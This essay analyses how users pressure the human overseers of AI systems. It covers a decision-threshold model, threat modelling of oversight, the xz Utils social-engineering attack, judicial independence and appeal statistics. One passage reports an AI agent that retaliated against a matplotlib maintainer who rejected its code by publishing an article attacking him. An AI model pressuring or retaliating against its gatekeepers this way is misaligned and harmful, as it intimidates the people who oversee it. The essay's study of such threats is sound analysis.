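# Social pressure from users on the humans who oversee AI systems

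## Overseers, users and the ways one can press the other

Human oversight of AI means that a person supervises an AI system and can change, stop or reverse what it does. Hospitals, shops, banks and social media companies use it, mostly to catch the systems' mistakes. But the people these systems serve often want a particular answer, and some try to get it from the overseer.

For example, a shop might use an AI system to handle refunds. A customer returns a coat after the deadline and writes that it arrived with a torn lining. The system refuses the refund, the customer demands a person, and the chat passes to an employee who can either pay or let the refusal stand. The employee has the order history and two blurry photographs. The customer threatens to leave a one-star review and complain to the manager unless the money arrives today. The threatened review makes refusing more unpleasant for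 the employee but, unlike the photographs, is not evidence of whether the coat arrived torn.

People disagree about whether organisations should keep that second sort of thing away from the people who decide. Few studies directly measure how users affect the overseers of AI systems. Most of the relevant findings concern doctors, auditors, call-centre staff and others who made decisions without AI, so each one requires a judgement about how far it applies to AI oversight.

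### Who is the user and who is the overseer

The employee is the overseer, a human with the authority to approve, change, stop or reverse what an AI system recommends or does. The customer is the user, the person whom the system serves or decides about. If the employee pays after the system has refused, that is an override, a decision to depart from the system's recommendation or action. Handing the decision from the system to the employee is an escalation, as is handing it from a junior employee to someone with more authority. If the employee also refuses and the customer formally asks the shop to review the decision, that is an appeal.

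The literature uses "user" for different parties. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) notes that the first draft of the European Union's AI Act used the word for the organisation that deploys a system, and that the European Parliament proposed "deployer" instead to avoid confusion with end users. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses "user" for a radiologist who reads scans with an AI tool. It adds that "user" and "overseer" are roles, so the same radiologist can fill both.

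This matters most for clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians alerts or recommendations about a particular patient. The clinician operates the software and would ordinarily be called its user, but is also an overseer because he or she has the authority to depart from the recommendation. For questions of social pressure, the patient is the user, because the patient wants the antibiotic or the scan, lives with the result and can complain about a refusal.

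There is some precedent for calling patients users. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) treats a patient who talks to a mental health chatbot as the user, and the staff who watch the conversation for signs of danger as the overseers. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, makes the same distinction. Those patients operate the chatbot themselves, so calling a patient who never touches the software a user goes a step further. One reason to do so is that, according to *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026), research on oversight usually centres on the professional who operates the system, at the expense of the person who has to live under the decision.

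In content moderation, users are account holders, and a case often involves two of them. One wrote the post, and the other sent a user report, a notice to the platform that some content or account breaks its rules. They may well press the same moderator in opposite directions.

Users may press an overseer either to override the software or to accept its recommendation. For example, a patient may want a drug that the software warns against, or a scan that it recommends but the clinician doubts. If the clinician gives way on the scan, this is much harder to spot afterwards, because the record shows only that the clinician agreed with a recommendation.

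### What an overseer needs in order to be any use

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design systems classed as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

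As of December 2026 the article does not yet apply. An amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed it because of delays in the technical standards and in national enforcement arrangements. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside the regulated products that Annex I covers. A shop's refund system would probably fall outside both categories.

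Article 14 mentions only one distortion of the overseer's judgement, automation bias, and does not address the influence of the people the system serves. Sterz and colleagues find this choice odd because automation bias is just one of many psychological effects that can impair oversight.

Their own account starts from the purpose of oversight, which is to reduce risk. An overseer is therefore effective only if that person can reduce it, and they argue that this takes four things. The first is power to intervene ("causal power"), meaning that the overseer's actions must make a real difference to the system or its effects. An overseer lacks this power if the stop button is broken or if the organisation ignores the overseer by default. The second is knowledge ("epistemic access"), meaning that the overseer must understand the system, the risk and the available remedies well enough to know what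 to do and when. The third is self-control, the ability to choose any of the available courses of action and follow through, which a person who is badly short of sleep may lack. The fourth is fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer must want to reduce the risk while giving suitable weight to the interests of users and others. On this account, power, knowledge and self-control together make the overseer morally responsible, so an effective overseer is one who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions.

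User pressure mainly affects the overseer's intentions. Sterz and colleagues say that conflicting interests can make those intentions unfit for the role, and the refund employee acquires such an interest as soon as the customer mentions the manager. The problem is paying the refund to have a quieter afternoon, not feeling sympathy for the customer, since fitting intentions already include concern for users.

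User pressure threatens an overseer's self-control only when it is severe. Ditz and colleagues, in their security analysis of human oversight, classify coercion as an attack on self-control, because someone else then controls the overseer's actions, and bribery as an attack on fitting intentions. Most user pressure is far milder than coercion. Sterz and colleagues distinguish options that only seem to exist from options that are real but unattractive, and refusing a customer who threatens a bad review is surely a real but unattractive option. By their definitions, an employee who gives in to the threat is still morally responsible for the refund and fails only as an overseer. The case of a nurse alone at night with a shouting patient is harder to classify.

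Users who demand speed put overseers under time pressure. According to Sterz and colleagues, time pressure undermines an overseer's knowledge and, in extreme cases, also removes the power to intervene, for instance when the overseer has only a split second to override the system. Users can otherwise do little to reduce an overseer's formal power.

Sterz and colleagues' work is conceptual, and they say that tracing some influences to particular conditions will take considerable empirical research. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), applies the four conditions to Australia's Robodebt scheme. Between 2016 and 2019, an automated system compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without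 a proper review because internal targets prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy. The EDPS attributes this to a lack of fitting intentions in people who had the power and the understanding to do better. The case is fair evidence that personal incentives can undermine a human check on an automated system. It is only an analogy for user pressure, since the pressure came from management and the people who received the notices wanted the opposite result.

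### Where users get their leverage

User pressure is anything a user does that makes refusal or delay worse for the overseer, apart from the information it carries. Auditing has a close parallel in "client pressure", which *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) describes as pressure to yield to a client's wishes, proper or improper, or the anticipation of such pressure. Anticipation matters for overseers too, since an employee who has had three complaints this month can feel pressure from a fourth customer who makes no threat.

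A user's ability to impose such costs depends on four things:

- Access to the overseer. Someone who can only fill in a form has less to work with than someone who can phone, sit in the consulting room or keep a chat window open. Access has honest uses too: Ditz and colleagues include a direct channel from users to overseers in their model because user reports are an important signal that something has gone wrong. Some forms of oversight begin only when an affected person asks, and rights to human review can guarantee that somebody will answer.
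- Knowledge of the overseer's identity. A customer who has dealt with "the support team" can complain about the shop. With a name, the customer can complain about the employee, or look the employee up. Patients nearly always know who their doctor is, and many will be back next month.
- Power to reward or punish. This covers ratings, complaints, lawsuits and abuse, but also gifts, thanks and repeat business, because an overseer who refuses gives those up.
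- Control over timing. Users can set deadlines, call just before closing, refuse to leave, or send so many reports at once that every case in the queue gets less attention.

Users' power to punish overseers often depends on the employer. A one-star rating is slightly unpleasant on its own, but it does the employee far more harm if a manager counts ratings at the end of the month. The EDPS makes a related point about organisations, that overseers can act freely only if they do not fear consequences at work for overriding a system. An angry message that would be nearly harmless in one company can therefore threaten someone's pay in another.

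Users can have one of the four kinds of leverage without the others. People who report a post seldom know which moderator will read the report, but enough of them can still overwhelm the queue. A patient knows the doctor's name and has the doctor's full attention for ten minutes, but may have no other doctor to turn to. Shielding is any arrangement that limits users' power to reach, identify, reward, punish or hurry an overseer. It can remove one kind of leverage and leave the others in place.

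Pressure can do little to change the outcome unless the overseer has discretion, meaning room to decide a case either way. If the shop's rules forbid every late refund and the employee cannot make exceptions, the customer can make the employee miserable and still not get the money.

### Separating pressure from information

Users rarely send pressure and information separately. A patient who says "My chest pain is worse and I'll sue if you send me home" is reporting a symptom and making a threat. A small model helps to distinguish the two.

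Let p be the probability that a request is sound, in the sense that an overseer with all the facts would grant it. Granting an unsound request causes a loss L, and refusing a sound one causes a loss G. Refusing also costs the overseer s personally, whether or not the refusal is right. The expected loss from granting is then (1 − p)L, and the expected loss from refusing is pG + s. The overseer grants the request when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

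p > (L − s)/(L + G)

The right-hand side is the approval threshold, or how probable it must be that a request is sound before the overseer grants it. Information changes p, while pressure changes s and therefore the threshold. Gaube and colleagues similarly describe the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task in which overseers gather evidence until they have enough to justify acting, and in which the perceived downsides of errors and interventions affect how they interpret that evidence.

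Suppose that L = 9 and G = 1, so that a wrongful approval is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal. That ratio would be high for a coat but not for a dangerous drug. Without pressure, the threshold is 0.9. If the user makes refusal worse for the overseer by s = 2, the threshold falls to 0.7.

The overseer initially gives the request a 0.6 probability of being sound, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The user then sends a document that is twice as likely to accompany a sound request as an unsound one. This doubles the odds to 3 to 1 and raises the probability to 0.75.

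| | No pressure (threshold 0.9) | Pressure (threshold 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the document (p = 0.6) | Refuse | Refuse |
| With the document (p = 0.75) | Refuse | Approve |

Neither the document nor the pressure would have won approval alone, but together they do. If asked afterwards, the overseer could sincerely say that the document settled it, and nobody reading the file could easily prove otherwise. Yet at p = 0.75, leaving s aside, approval carries an expected loss of 2.25 and refusal one of 0.75, so the overseer has avoided a personal loss of 2 by adding 1.5 to everyone else's expected loss.

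The example assumes that the overseer feels L and G in full, which is generous to the overseer. An employee on an hourly wage probably does not feel the shop's losses in full. If the overseer feels only a fraction k of L and G, s/k replaces s in the formula. If k is one half, the same pressure of 2 lowers the threshold to 0.5, and the request succeeds at p = 0.6 without any document.

The model is also too simple because a larger s can only lower the threshold, and once s reaches L the overseer approves everything. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* reviews research on human auditors, who check company accounts and are paid by their clients. In that research, client pressure moves auditors towards the client's position up to a limit, but intense pressure can have the reverse effect. This may be because auditors treat a threat as evidence and wonder why a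 client with sound accounts would push so hard, so p drops while s rises. These auditors had no AI recommendation to approve or override. The findings therefore give some reason to doubt that more pressure always leads to more approval, but they don't show where the turning point would lie for a doctor or a moderator.

A penalty for delay shortens checking, just as a penalty for refusing lowers the threshold for approval. An overseer keeps checking as long as the expected benefit of another look exceeds the penalty for waiting, and a user who demands an immediate answer raises that penalty. With p = 0.6 and no penalty for refusing, the overseer would refuse, at an expected loss of 0.6, so even a conclusive check is worth at most 0.6. If the user's impatience raises the penalty for waiting to 1, the overseer refuses without checking, which is not what the user wanted. With p = 0.75 and s =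 2, the overseer would approve, at an expected loss of 2.25. A conclusive check would reduce that loss to 0.5, because it leaves a one-in-four chance of having to refuse and incur the penalty of 2. The check is therefore worth 1.75, and if the penalty for waiting is any higher, the overseer approves without checking. Time pressure alone locks in the answer the overseer already favours, so it helps the user most when the penalty for refusing has already made the overseer favour approval.

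## The case for shielding overseers from users

Advocates of shielding can draw on computer security, the rules that protect judges and auditors, and ordinary ideas about fairness. None of these arguments rests on experiments with overseers of AI, so each needs some adapting to apply to them.

### Oversight as something to attack

Ditz and colleagues, most of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, treat human oversight like a piece of software and ask how someone would break it. Security engineers call this threat modelling. It begins with a data-flow diagram, which maps who sends what to whom. In theirs, the overseer exchanges information with the AI system, with software that supports the oversight work and with superiors, and receives guidelines from an outside advisory board. Users send inputs to the AI system and receive its outputs, but they can also send feedback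 and reports directly to the overseer.

That line crosses a privilege boundary, a place in the diagram where one side has more rights than the other. These are usually rights to write data or run software. Ditz and colleagues add the right to intervene, so an overseer who can stop the AI system ranks above it, and users have only the rights they need. An advocate of shielding can go further than they do and argue that if the customer in the refund chat can make the employee issue a refund, the customer has in effect gained a right that the design withheld.

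Ditz and colleagues then review six standard types of attack. They discuss social engineering, the manipulation of people rather than machines, mainly as a way to steal passwords. For example, an overseer gives away a login in reply to an email that seems to come from the IT department, and the attacker then acts in the overseer's name. They count this as an attack on self-control, because someone else now directs what the overseer appears to do. They place coercion and bribery, the attacks on self-control and intentions mentioned earlier, under forbidden operations that the culprit can hide or deny.

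Ordinary user pressure fits none of these categories well. A customer who threatens a bad review steals no password, offers no money and is hardly coercing anyone. But the threat gives the employee a selfish reason to pay, as a bribe would, so anyone who worries about bribes should also worry a little about ratings. Ditz and colleagues also list three entry points for an attacker: the users' login, the overseers' login and superiors' access. The list leaves out the direct line from users to overseers, although the diagram includes it.

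They don't recommend cutting that line. They call user reports an important oversight signal, and in their worked example, an AI system that helps to diagnose retinal disease, the line represents the doctor's consultation with the patient. The only restriction they suggest on patients' access in that example is that staff should never leave patients alone with the equipment. To counter manipulation, they propose training, procedures for reporting attempted coercion to superiors, whistleblowing channels and rules on conflicts of interest. Their analysis supports the premise that people will try to attack AI systems through the overseers, but gives much less support to the conclusion that users should be kept away. It is also conceptual and includes no data on how often such attacks occur or succeed.

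### The xz Utils case

The best-documented attack of this kind targeted Lasse Collin, the volunteer maintainer of xz Utils, a free compression library on which many Linux systems depend. The attack did not involve AI, but Collin resembled an overseer in that he could approve or refuse other people's changes to the code. The people who pressured him presented themselves as users of the software.

Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the attack from public emails and code records. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, harmless improvements to the project. The following April a "Jigar Kumar" complained on its mailing list that Tan's work was not getting in, although Collin, the maintainer, had already accepted four of Tan's changes. In May a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised for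 being slow and mentioned that Tan might take on a bigger role. In June Kumar wrote that nothing would progress without a new maintainer. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Ens expressed sympathy but wrote that "the community desires more" and suggested that Collin hand over one of the two versions. A week later Collin wrote that Tan was practically a co-maintainer already.

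By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly. As a co-maintainer, Tan needed nobody's approval to do so, according to The Intercept (2024). In February 2024 Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on other people's servers. The developer Andres Freund discovered it the next month. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, credit the discovery partly to luck, because Freund found the backdoor after noticing that logins were using too much processor time. The release never got beyond testing.

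Kumar and Ens were probably fake identities. Cox notes that their email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, and thinks someone invented the pair to push Collin into giving Tan more control. Przymus and Durieux examined 307 mailing-list messages and 1,020 code changes. They also describe puppet accounts, but found no direct links between the accounts involved.

Cox writes of the pressure, "It worked." It very likely helped, but Tan had also done months of useful work for Collin, who was short of time, and nobody can say whether Collin would have shared control without the complaints. There was strikingly little pressure. Cox's timeline contains seven emails from Kumar and Ens over two months, and none of them threatens anything. They made it hard for Collin to refuse by making him feel that he was letting people down. Ginn and Arasaratnam (2024), in *Open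 Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering*, say that such attacks exploit maintainers' sense of duty, and they advise maintainers to be suspicious of exchanges that leave them feeling inadequate. They also warn of false urgency that leads a maintainer to review code less thoroughly.

Their alert describes a similar attempt on a JavaScript project. Several emails under different names demanded an urgent update to fix unspecified vulnerabilities, and asked the foundation that hosts the project to make the sender a maintainer. The emails went to a council that had security policies, and the senders got no access. An advocate of shielding would expect a council to resist pressure better than a tired volunteer, though one failed attempt is weak evidence for this.

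A later case involved an AI agent. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, rejected the agent's code, and the agent published an article attacking him by name. Shambaugh described this as an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper" (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to The Decoder, the agent's anonymous operator later said he had neither commissioned the article nor read it before it was published. The pressure came from the AI system rather than a user, and Shambaugh did not give in. But he points out in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that one person with a hundred agents could now do this to thousands of people. Overseers can therefore no longer judge how many people are angry from the number of angry messages they receive.

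### Judges and auditors

Courts protect judges even from honest litigants. In *The Federalist 79* (1788), Alexander Hamilton argued that judges should have a fixed income because "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will". He was concerned that the legislature might cut the pay of judges it disliked, but his reasoning applies to anyone who controls a decision maker's living, including a customer whose rating affects an employee's pay.

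The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Independence of the Judiciary* (1985) call for judges to decide cases without inducements, pressures or threats from any quarter. The law should secure their pay and term of office, and should generally protect them from being sued for damages over their judgments. Litigants do not choose their judge, because assigning cases is an internal matter for the court.

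Most of these rules remove the power to reward and punish judges. Judges remain identifiable, and the parties keep their right to a fair hearing. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rule 2.9 Ex parte communications* (2015) restricts access by forbidding judges to consider what one side tells them about a case in the other's absence, with narrow exceptions for matters such as scheduling and emergencies. A litigant can still put the whole argument to the judge, as long as the opponent has a chance to hear it and answer.

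Auditors have a harder problem, because their clients pay them. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, responsible for hiring and paying a listed company's auditor. It also barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and required the partner in charge of an audit to step aside after five years. The company still pays the auditor, but the managers who prepared the accounts have less power to reward or punish it. Field evidence is needed to show whether these rules make audits more accurate.

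Such rules protect trust in decisions as well as their accuracy. A judge who hopes for a job with one of the parties might still decide the case correctly, but the loser would have no good reason to believe it. Similarly, someone whose post is removed after a thousand user reports can't tell whether the post broke the rules or the moderator just wanted the reports to stop.

A judge stands between two parties and works for neither, but the refund employee works for the shop, so shielding the employee from the customer would leave the shop's influence untouched. The comparison with judges fits content moderation better, because the author of a post and the person who reported it want opposite things, although the platform has interests of its own. In all these settings, the judicial model supports taking away users' power to punish overseers, but not refusing to hear users.

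### Users who do not push

Suppose two customers send the shop equally good evidence about their coats, and the employee thinks each request has a 0.75 probability of being sound. In the earlier example, pressure lowered the approval threshold from 0.9 to 0.7. The employee therefore refunds the customer who threatens a complaint but not the polite one.

If refunds are limited, giving in to customers who push also takes refunds away from those who don't. Suppose 100 customers ask for late refunds and the shop can afford 30. Twenty of them push and eighty do not, and in both groups the probability that a request is sound is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Staff who treated everyone alike would grant every request above 0.7, which gives 6 refunds to the customers who push and 24 to the rest. If pressure lowers the threshold for the first group to 0.4, that group gets 12 refunds. That leaves 18 for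 the other eighty customers, so their threshold rises to 0.775. Six refunds have then gone to customers who pushed, whose requests had on average a 55% chance of being sound, instead of to six customers who didn't, whose requests averaged 74%.

Many of the things overseers hand out are scarce in this way, including specialist appointments and moderators' time. When they aren't scarce, the organisation bears the cost, and the only remaining complaint is that equal cases were treated unequally. The organisation could fix that by being more generous to the quiet customers, so fairness alone does not show that the stricter threshold was right.

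The argument also assumes that people with good and bad claims are equally likely to press them. If customers whose coats arrived torn complain more insistently than customers who are lying about the damage, insistence is evidence that a claim is good and deserves some weight. Even then, an overseer who relies on it will underrate good claims from people who dislike conflict, lack the time for it or don't speak the language well.

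### Most users are not attackers

Ditz and colleagues have in mind attacks by criminals, foreign governments and misbehaving AI agents. A patient who wants antibiotics for a sore throat is none of these, and designing a clinic to guard against bribery and coercion seems excessive, even insulting.

The reply is that the approval threshold depends on the consequences of a refusal for the overseer, not on the user's motives. A threat to complain lowers the threshold as much when it comes from an honest customer as when it comes from a fraudster. Consequences that nobody intended as pressure may have a similar effect. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who have to file a report after each override may hold back from overriding when they lack a good explanation, even though the report is meant to make them more careful. Open-source maintainers face honest pressure too. Ginn and Arasaratnam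 describe small teams overwhelmed by companies that depend on their work and contribute very little back.

Pressure from honest users could even do more total damage than pressure from attackers, because there is so much more of it. Suppose 100 requests succeed only because of pressure, with the earlier losses of 9 for a wrongful approval and 1 for a wrongful refusal. Ninety-nine come from honest users and have a 0.8 probability of being sound. Approving one of these carries an expected loss of 1.8 and refusing it a loss of 0.8, so pressure adds 1 each time, or 99 altogether. The hundredth comes from an attacker and is certainly unsound, so approving it adds 9. But the result depends heavily on the stakes. If a wrongful refund is no worse than a wrongful refusal, the threshold without pressure is 0.5, and the honest requests would have succeeded anyway.

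Organisations also cannot easily shield overseers from attackers only. Przymus and Durieux find that even the suspicious things Tan did often look like the work of a skilled and enthusiastic contributor, and that maintainers who scrutinise everyone risk driving good people away. A shield that works against disguised attackers will therefore also inconvenience honest users, and its advocates have to show that this is worth it.

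### Predictions and possible refutations

If the case for shielding is right, overseers under pressure should grant more requests than overseers who have the same evidence but face no pressure. The experiments on anger and compensation test something close to this. Independent reviewers with all the facts should also reverse a larger share of these extra approvals than of other approvals. Simply comparing reversal rates could mislead, because people who push might have stronger cases to begin with, so a good test would vary the pressure at random and keep the evidence fixed. Taking away users' leverage while still passing on their information should also reduce wrongful approvals by enough to outweigh any new wrongful refusals.

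Several findings would count heavily against the case for shielding. Pressure might leave decisions unchanged, or make overseers stricter, as intense pressure sometimes does with auditors. The extra approvals given under pressure might be as sound as the others, which would mean that users mostly push when they have a good claim. Or shielded overseers might miss facts that only a persistent user would have raised, and wrongly refuse more people than they protect from bad approvals.

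A study of ordinary customers that found no effect would undermine the reply about honest pressure and most of the fairness argument, but it would provide little evidence about rare, determined attackers like those behind the xz backdoor. To refute the security argument, researchers would have to find that overseers resist planned campaigns just as well when users can reach and punish them as when users cannot.

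## The case for keeping overseers within users' reach

An overseer who never hears from users relies on the AI system for information about each case and on the employer for the standard of good work. Critics of shielding overseers from users distrust both sources. They argue that users often have information the system lacks, that people have a right to be heard when someone decides against them, and that an overseer users can't reach ends up serving only the employer.

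### What users know and what they are owed

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how users can know things that a reviewer does not. The system took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly across the year's fortnights, but benefits depended on what the person earned in each fortnight. Someone who had worked all summer and lost the job in autumn could therefore get a debt notice while owing nothing. That person knew which months they had worked, but a reviewer who looked only at the system's figures did not.

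Users also know which facts to leave out, but even a one-sided account helps the overseer if people with sound requests are more likely to be able to give it than people with unsound ones, as with the document in the refund example.

The right to a hearing does not depend on accuracy. Even if an AI system made almost no mistakes and hearings almost never changed a result, many people would still object to losing a benefit without a chance to answer. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* frames this as whether a person can still question and reshape a decision. It draws on research about recourse, the ability to get an unfavourable decision changed, and cites Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's view that people need to be able to reverse such decisions reliably, rather than once by luck. Researchers who write about AI often call a system "contestable" if people can appeal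 its decisions to someone with the power to change them.

By that standard, a refund that depends on reaching a soft-hearted employee is poor recourse, even for the customer who gets it. The rules for judges also show that a fair hearing requires much less than the full range of user pressure. The argument therefore counts against shields that block information, but it hardly applies to those that only stop users from punishing the overseer.

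### Overseers who hear only from the employer

Companies that automate customer service have reasons to keep customers away from staff. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a measure called containment, the share of conversations that never reach an employee. It counts customers who gave up as successes, along with those whose problems the chatbot solved. Pricing can work against this incentive. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), Zendesk, which sells customer service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. It therefore earns nothing when a chatbot fails and hands the customer over.

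The employer's influence fits easily into the earlier model. Let c be the penalty that the employer attaches to each approval, perhaps through a target for keeping costs down. The overseer now grants a request when (1 − p)L + c is smaller than pG + s, so the approval threshold becomes

p > (L + c − s)/(L + G)

Suppose wrongly approving a medical treatment does 4 units of harm and wrongly refusing it does 6. Without outside pressure, an overseer should approve the treatment if the probability that it is appropriate is above 0.4. If the employer's target adds a penalty of 3 to every approval, that threshold rises to 0.7. If users then add a penalty of 3 to every refusal, it returns to 0.4. Protecting the overseer from users while leaving the employer's target in place would therefore make decisions worse.

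This is a valid objection to shielding overseers from users without also shielding them from their employer, but it is a weak defence of pressure. The two forces cancel here because they are equal in size. A patient who doesn't push still faces a threshold of 0.7, so an overseer who thinks that patient's request has a 0.6 chance of being sound will refuse it, even though the expected loss is 3.6 from refusing and 1.6 from approving. An advocate of shielding can also reply that the employer should drop the target.

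### Legal rights to reach a person

Several laws give users a way to reach a human. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organisation may make such decisions if a contract requires them, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them. In the first two cases, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide its own safeguards.

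The word "solely" limits this right. Article 22 generally does not apply if an employee makes a genuine decision with the help of an AI system's recommendation, so the user may have no right under it to reach that employee. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities (2018) also rules out token reviews. The reviewer needs the authority and ability to change the decision, and should consider any further information the person supplies.

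Online platforms have more detailed duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. Article 20 requires all but the smallest to accept complaints about their moderation decisions, free of charge, for at least six months after each decision. Both the author of a removed post and a person whose report the platform rejected can complain. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, which platforms may not leave to automation alone. Article 23 requires platforms to suspend the processing of complaints from people who keep sending manifestly unfounded ones. Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, but its decision does not bind the platform.

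The newest US rules concern customer service. California's AB 1609 takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to PYMNTS, companies with revenue above $500 million will have 15 minutes to connect a customer to a staff member or schedule a return call, and each violation can cost them up to $5,000.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule on 20 October 2026 that would apply to any company doing business in the city whose customer service is wholly or almost wholly automated, including through old-fashioned phone menus, as Sundaram reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (2026). Companies would have to disclose at the start that the customer is dealing with a machine. The rule would bar them from repeatedly sending customers to irrelevant menus or giving them wrong answers. Fines would start at $525 and reach $3,500 for a third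 violation. According to Brinsa, companies would also have to compensate the customers they harmed.

Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, summarises the proposal as a duty to connect people with a human quickly when a chatbot cannot help. The draft is less strict. Brinsa explains that the city would presume that a company with no route to a person is breaking the rule, but the company could try to rebut the presumption. Customers would take a single step, such as pressing 0, to join a queue and get an estimated wait. If nobody is free or the queue is unreasonably long, the company could instead offer one of seven alternatives, which include an email address and a callback request.

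The rule is not yet in force. The city scheduled a hearing for 19 November, and the public can comment until 18 December, according to Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026). The law firm WilmerHale's client alert *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) urges companies to comment before the city settles the final text, so the details may change.

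None of these laws requires an organisation to tell users which employee decided their case, or to let them rate that employee, so they give users access without adding much power to punish. The usefulness of that access varies. The European data protection guidance calls for a reviewer who can change the result, whereas a customer in New York might press 0 and reach someone who can only apologise. Brinsa calls this having "staffed the dead end". Neely (2026), in *Where a no gets decided (Customer service)*, likewise asks whether a refused customer can still reach someone with the authority to say yes. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, a representative without that authority lacks causal power and is therefore not an overseer.

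### How often appeals succeed

The strongest evidence for keeping overseers within users' reach is that appeals often succeed, which shows that reaching a person gives users more than a chance to complain.

The largest set of figures comes from Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that many older Americans choose instead of the government's traditional Medicare. These plans often require prior authorisation, which means the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient gets it. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), which uses the insurers' own reports to the government, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients, or doctors acting for them, appealed 11.5% of these denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed. Insurers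 therefore reversed roughly 380,000 denials at least partly, while more than 3.6 million were never appealed.

Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the figures don't separate those reviews from purely human ones. The figures are therefore evidence about appeals in a field that is adopting AI, rather than about overseers of AI in particular.

Appeals don't succeed at the same rate everywhere. In traditional Medicare, patients or those acting for them appealed 6.4% of prior-authorisation denials in 2022 and won only 28.7% of those appeals, according to KFF. Traditional Medicare requires prior authorisation for only a few services, so the difference from Medicare Advantage could come from the kind of request as easily as from the reviewers. Medicare Advantage insurers also vary. Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed denials, while Kaiser reversed 51.0%.

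Success rates are not always high where few people appeal, even though one might expect only those with the best cases to bother. In traditional Medicare, 1.5% of medical equipment denials were appealed and 63.9% of those appeals succeeded, compared with 19.6% and 26.3% for ambulance transport. But Kaiser members appealed just 1.6% of denials, the lowest share of any large insurer, and also won least often.

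The European Commission has reported that independent dispute bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The platforms' own complaint systems have reversed about 30% of the decisions users have challenged since 2024. Platforms moderate with both software and people, so this evidence is closer to AI oversight than the Medicare figures are, but it doesn't show which decisions a person oversaw.

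The European reversals are harder to explain as giving in to a persistent user, because the dispute body did not make the original decision and doesn't have to deal with the user again. But it has some reason to be generous to users, since platforms pay most of its fees and it gets cases only when users bring them. Some reversals also involve no judgment of the post. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body based in Dublin, has found for users by default when platforms failed to send it the disputed content.

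### Correcting errors or rewarding persistence

We cannot tell from a high reversal rate how many denials were wrong. Suppose an insurer denies 100 requests, patients appeal 10 of the denials, and the insurer reverses 8. Assume all 10 appeal decisions were right. Nobody has reviewed the other 90 denials, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 8%, if all 90 were right, to 98%, if all 90 were wrong. The same calculation for Medicare Advantage in 2024 gives a range from about 9% to 98%.

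Even the 8% figure is right only if the insurer reversed its decisions because they were wrong. If 5 of the 8 refusals were justified and the insurer gave way just to avoid a long argument, the appeals have uncovered only 3 wrong denials, and if that was true of all 8, they have uncovered none.

In the model, an appeal can succeed by raising p, the probability that the request is sound, through a second look at the file or a new scan. It can also succeed by raising s, the penalty for refusing, because defending a refusal takes work. Medicare Advantage insurers must send any denial they uphold on appeal to an independent reviewer, which gives them a reason to check the file properly but also a reason to give up on cases they might have won.

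KFF notes that a reversal may mean that the first request lacked the documents to justify it. In that case the first reviewer judged the file correctly, even though the patient should have had the treatment. Such a reversal supports the argument for access because the patient's side supplied a fact that the overseer lacked, and only reversals that were concessions count against the argument.

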